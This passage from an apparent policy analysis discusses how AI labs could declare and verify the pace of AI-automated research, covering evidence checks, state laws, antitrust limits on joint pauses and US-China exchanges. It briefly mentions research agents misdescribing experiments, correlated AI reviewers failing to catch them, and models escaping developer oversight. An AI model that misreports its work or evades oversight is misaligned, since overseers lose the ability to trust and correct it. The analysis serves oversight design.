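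A declaration could be false even if everyone who signed it believed it. A heavier penalty would not make the signers confess, because they would not know it was false, but it might persuade the lab to check its records more carefully.

Adding more AI reviewers may help little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewing model misses 10% of the experiments that an agent has described wrongly. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut this to 1% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. A copy of the first model would probably miss the same experiments, leaving the rate near 10%. Outside analysts can have this problem too. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics of the note on Anthropic but that no second person had.

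A lab could have people re-rate a sample, use another developer's model as a reviewer, and say which model produced each figure. Cloud bills and power meter readings are especially useful because the lab's agents should have no way to edit them.

### When weak signals add up

Suppose a rival thinks a lab is equally likely to be slow or fast, and checks five signals. A slow lab would pass each one 90% of the time, and a fast lab would manage to pass each one 60% of the time. Passing one signal raises the rival's belief that the lab is slow from 50% to only 60%. If the signals are independent for both types of lab, a slow lab passes all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a fast lab 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A lab that passes all five is therefore 88% likely to be slow.

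By the same calculation, 41% of slow labs would fail at least one of the five tests, so a rival that insisted on full agreement would wrongly reject them. If the rival accepts at least four passes out of five, 92% of slow labs succeed, but so do 34% of fast ones, and success raises the rival's belief that a lab is slow only to 73%. A rival would do better to ask about a mismatch than to treat it as proof of cheating.

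If all five figures come from one database that the lab controls, a fast lab that can alter one figure can alter the rest to match. The rival then learns no more from five passes than from one, so its belief stays at 60% however long the declaration is.

Evidence about AI research tends to come from the company it describes, which makes it easier to fake. Anthropic wrote in June that public benchmarks could not show how much AI was speeding up AI development, and that measuring it required direct evidence from inside the companies. The internal tests, monitoring and staff survey behind the February risk report all came from Anthropic. METR's longer assessment added interviews and compute data, which would have made a false account harder to maintain, but Anthropic still supplied the data and employed the people METR interviewed.

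A stronger bundle of signals would draw on people with different employers and different reasons to be truthful. A power company could confirm a data centre's electricity use, a cloud provider could confirm the lab's bills, and an auditor could confirm its accounts. The assessor could then compare these with the lab's job records and with what employees said in interviews. Public records of discoveries could also provide evidence. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had made discoveries more frequent. Labs do not control the whole record, although they can delay publishing their own discoveries.

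Independent sources can agree with each other and still all miss the same activity. Chip counts, electricity bills and compute logs might all look normal even if a small team had found a much better training method using a few undeclared chips.

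## Who should receive the declarations, and could exchanging them backfire?

Someone has to read even a well-supported declaration and decide how to respond. The choice of recipient determines which secrets leave the lab and whether anyone can act on an alarming figure.

### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | What the lab exposes | Who can act on a bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever it publishes, to everyone at once | Customers, investors, voters and rivals, though none of them has to |
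| A government, in confidence | Possibly a great deal, but to few people | Officials, as far as the law allows |
| A neutral body that releases totals | Details to the body and little to anyone else | The body, if it has any powers |
| Rivals directly | Figures and plans to the people best able to use them | Each rival, by slowing down or speeding up |

A lab can tell a government more than it would tell the public, but a confidential report does little to reassure a rival that never sees it. Governments also have their own aims, which can conflict with a lab's. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts two disputes between Anthropic and the US government this year. In February the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous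 weapons. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing the models from every customer. Neither dispute concerned a pace declaration, but they may make a lab hesitate to give officials alarming figures about its research pace.

Combined figures protect secrets only if enough labs take part. If a neutral body published the combined research compute of two labs, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. With more labs, a combined figure can hide one whose research is accelerating much more than the others'. If four labs have an acceleration factor of 1 and a fifth has a factor of 3, the average is only 1.4. The body would do better to publish a rounded figure for each lab, keep the supporting records to itself, and alert a government when a lab passes an agreed level.

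The heads of the three leading labs disagree about what kind of body this should be. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block a model's release from the start. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an American-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, which would use access to models and markets as leverage. All three proposals focus on models and safety standards, so each body would need extra authority to ask about research that has not yet produced a model for release.

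### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must send a state emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries stay confidential. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model escapes its developer's control. The law does not require developers to report how fast their research is moving or how much of it AI does.

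The law may also miss some of the models doing the research, since most Claude models released in 2026 fall below its training threshold by Anthropic's count. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. If Anthropic's count does too, a lab could run its research agents on such a model without having to send the state a summary about it. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

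SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a lab's compliance with its own published safety framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. Declaring a false acceleration factor would not clearly break this rule. The case for a violation would be stronger if the lab's framework included a pace threshold, as Anthropic's safety policy does, because the lab would then be misdescribing its compliance. Even then, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in as revenue every eight minutes last quarter.

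The law protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list outside assessors such as METR among the people they may tell.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amendments, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), require similar summaries of internal risk, but labs need state approval for any schedule other than quarterly. Labs must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The text does not mention research pace either, but it lets the responsible state office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could probably ask for pace figures without a new law.

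In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large labs (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but would let a lab require them to read it on site without taking notes. The lab would then publish a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor would check whether the lab had followed the act and its own framework, so a lab that left pace out of its framework could pass the audit while its research accelerated.

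Europe's voluntary code comes closest to asking for a pace declaration. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks labs that sign it to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. Before releasing a model, a lab also has to describe how it has used that model to develop others and outline how it will develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

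The code's timeline estimates are not rates, but changes in them could reveal that research has sped up. Suppose a lab said in January 2027 that it expected to reach the next tier in January 2028, and in April changed that date to July 2027. The expected wait, counted from April, would have dropped from nine months to three. Either research had sped up or the first estimate was poor, and the European Commission's AI Office, which receives the estimates in confidence, could ask the lab which. But the reports on individual models are due only before release, so they may reveal little about a model that a lab keeps for internal research.

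In June the White House issued an executive order that, according to Fudan's analysis, favoured voluntary partnerships over mandatory approval. In September Lehane asked Congress for binding rules, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### How an exchange could do harm

A lab that learns how far behind it is may race harder. It would also face pressure from investors, since about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to an Axios estimate. But a lab without information has to guess. If it assumes a rival's acceleration factor is 3, a checked declaration of 1.8 would give it less reason to race, and one of 4 would give it more. Labs can limit the damage by exchanging acceleration factors instead of capability scores, since a factor does not show how far ahead a rival is.

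Declarations can also reveal a lab's methods, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Even a percentage can help rivals. If a lab's spending on reinforcement learning jumped from 20% to 60% of its research compute just before its models improved sharply, they would know to investigate reinforcement learning. Declaring only broad categories would hide this, and an assessor could still see the breakdown. Publishing late would also protect methods, but the figures would be out of date.

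False comfort is harder to prevent. Officials who receive a summary every quarter may assume somebody has checked it, but SB 53 does not require anyone to do so. Each declaration should therefore list the models and sites it covers and name whoever checked the figures, or state that nobody did. This would not stop a lab from lying, but officials would be less likely to assume that unchecked figures had been verified.

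Labs could also use safety talks as cover for an ordinary cartel. They might delay expensive new models to save money or agree on standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. A government observer and a ban on discussing prices would help, and publishing any agreement to slow down would let customers and smaller competitors object. Agreements between competitors to slow down are already legally suspect in the United States, which is a problem for labs that want to slow down for safety.

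### When competitors agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they generally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

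Safety might not be an acceptable defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and possible triple damages.

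The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. A lab that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement among labs carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause more credible would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists.

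Exchanging figures without promising to slow down is safer, though it still carries some risk. If two labs told each other every quarter when they expected to launch their next models, both could relax their schedules without discussing it. Knowing each other's acceleration factor from last quarter would help them do this much less than knowing next quarter's launch dates.

A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. According to ProMarket, the department quickly issued several to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and such a letter makes a later case much less likely but doesn't rule one out. In February 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market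 think tank, used the inquiry to ask for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 bill from U.S. Senators Schiff and Banks, would go further by letting companies share information about serious AI risks, including the risk that AI improves itself and escapes oversight. Companies could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

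The protection for sharing information does not cover prices or costs. In a pace declaration, a lab's total processing time would probably be safe to share, but its spending on compute might not be, and neither might the capital share that Chan and colleagues proposed as a measure, since it would reveal cost information. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so the public might not know that labs had agreed to slow down. This protects sensitive details but makes collusion harder for outsiders to spot.

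A legal duty to stop at specified thresholds would avoid most of these difficulties, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What the United States and China could tell each other

Analysts in each country suspect that the other side's interest in restraint is a competitive move. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. The Fudan scholars argue that states could use a pause led by companies to compete with each other. They also point out that Anthropic's limits on military use mostly protect Americans, while the company reportedly has engineers helping the National Security Agency with offensive hacking.

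Their practical objections are that labs can train models in secret, that the technology would change several times during negotiations, and that no agreement could cover thousands of companies and research groups. These are serious problems for a global pause, but they apply less to an exchange of declarations, which could start with a few labs and without an agreed limit. The analysis also comes from a university research centre, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba would accept.

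Compute is the easiest figure to check, but Chinese labs have a particular reason to hide it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to better access to compute. An honest Chinese declaration would show Washington how well its restrictions were working and perhaps where to tighten them. A Chinese lab could instead declare only the growth in its research compute, such as an increase of half since the last quarter. Verifying that growth would still require seeing the totals, so the two countries would need a checker that both trusted to keep them secret.

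The United States has its own secrets to protect. In May eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Washington would not let Chinese inspectors near those systems, but leaving classified work out of a declaration would give both countries an obvious place to hide research. An international inspector also could not test a model under an order like the one in June, which barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

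Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and their scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A first exchange could cover matters that neither side has much reason to hide, such as how each defines automated AI research, how much acceleration would worry it, and whom to call after an incident. Officials could add rounded acceleration factors later. Expert meetings are a good place to agree on the definitions, but only governments can decide what to do about chips and classified work.

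### After a worrying declaration

At present, a lab could truthfully report an alarming pace in California or New York and carry on, because neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets the state order a lab to slow its research. Labs that sign the European code promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but the labs themselves make the initial judgement.

Felstead describes a more definite procedure that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses work on it. Other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models while the problem is investigated and fixed. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

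Pace figures are too uncertain to trigger a pause automatically. Suppose five labs each make quarterly declarations, and measurement error gives each declaration a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so an automatic rule would wrongly halt research in most years.

Questions should therefore come first, with a short deadline. The lab might have changed its definitions or finished an unusually large training run. If its answers don't explain the figure, assessors should visit, look at the records and interview staff. Meanwhile, the lab could agree not to give its research agents any more compute. A few weeks of this would do little harm to an honest lab, and it would stop a lab from using the inquiry to extend its lead. A pause would follow only if the assessors found that research was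 moving faster than staff could oversee, or if the lab refused to let them check.

Other labs should not have to pause until an assessor has confirmed the problem. Otherwise, a lab that has fallen behind could exaggerate its pace to make the leaders pause.

The consequences should also be milder for a lab that reports bad news than for one that hides it. If honestly reporting a measurement of 2.3 leads straight to a shutdown, the next lab to measure 2.3 will have a strong reason to find a method that gives 1.9. The European code applies this principle to serious incidents by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.
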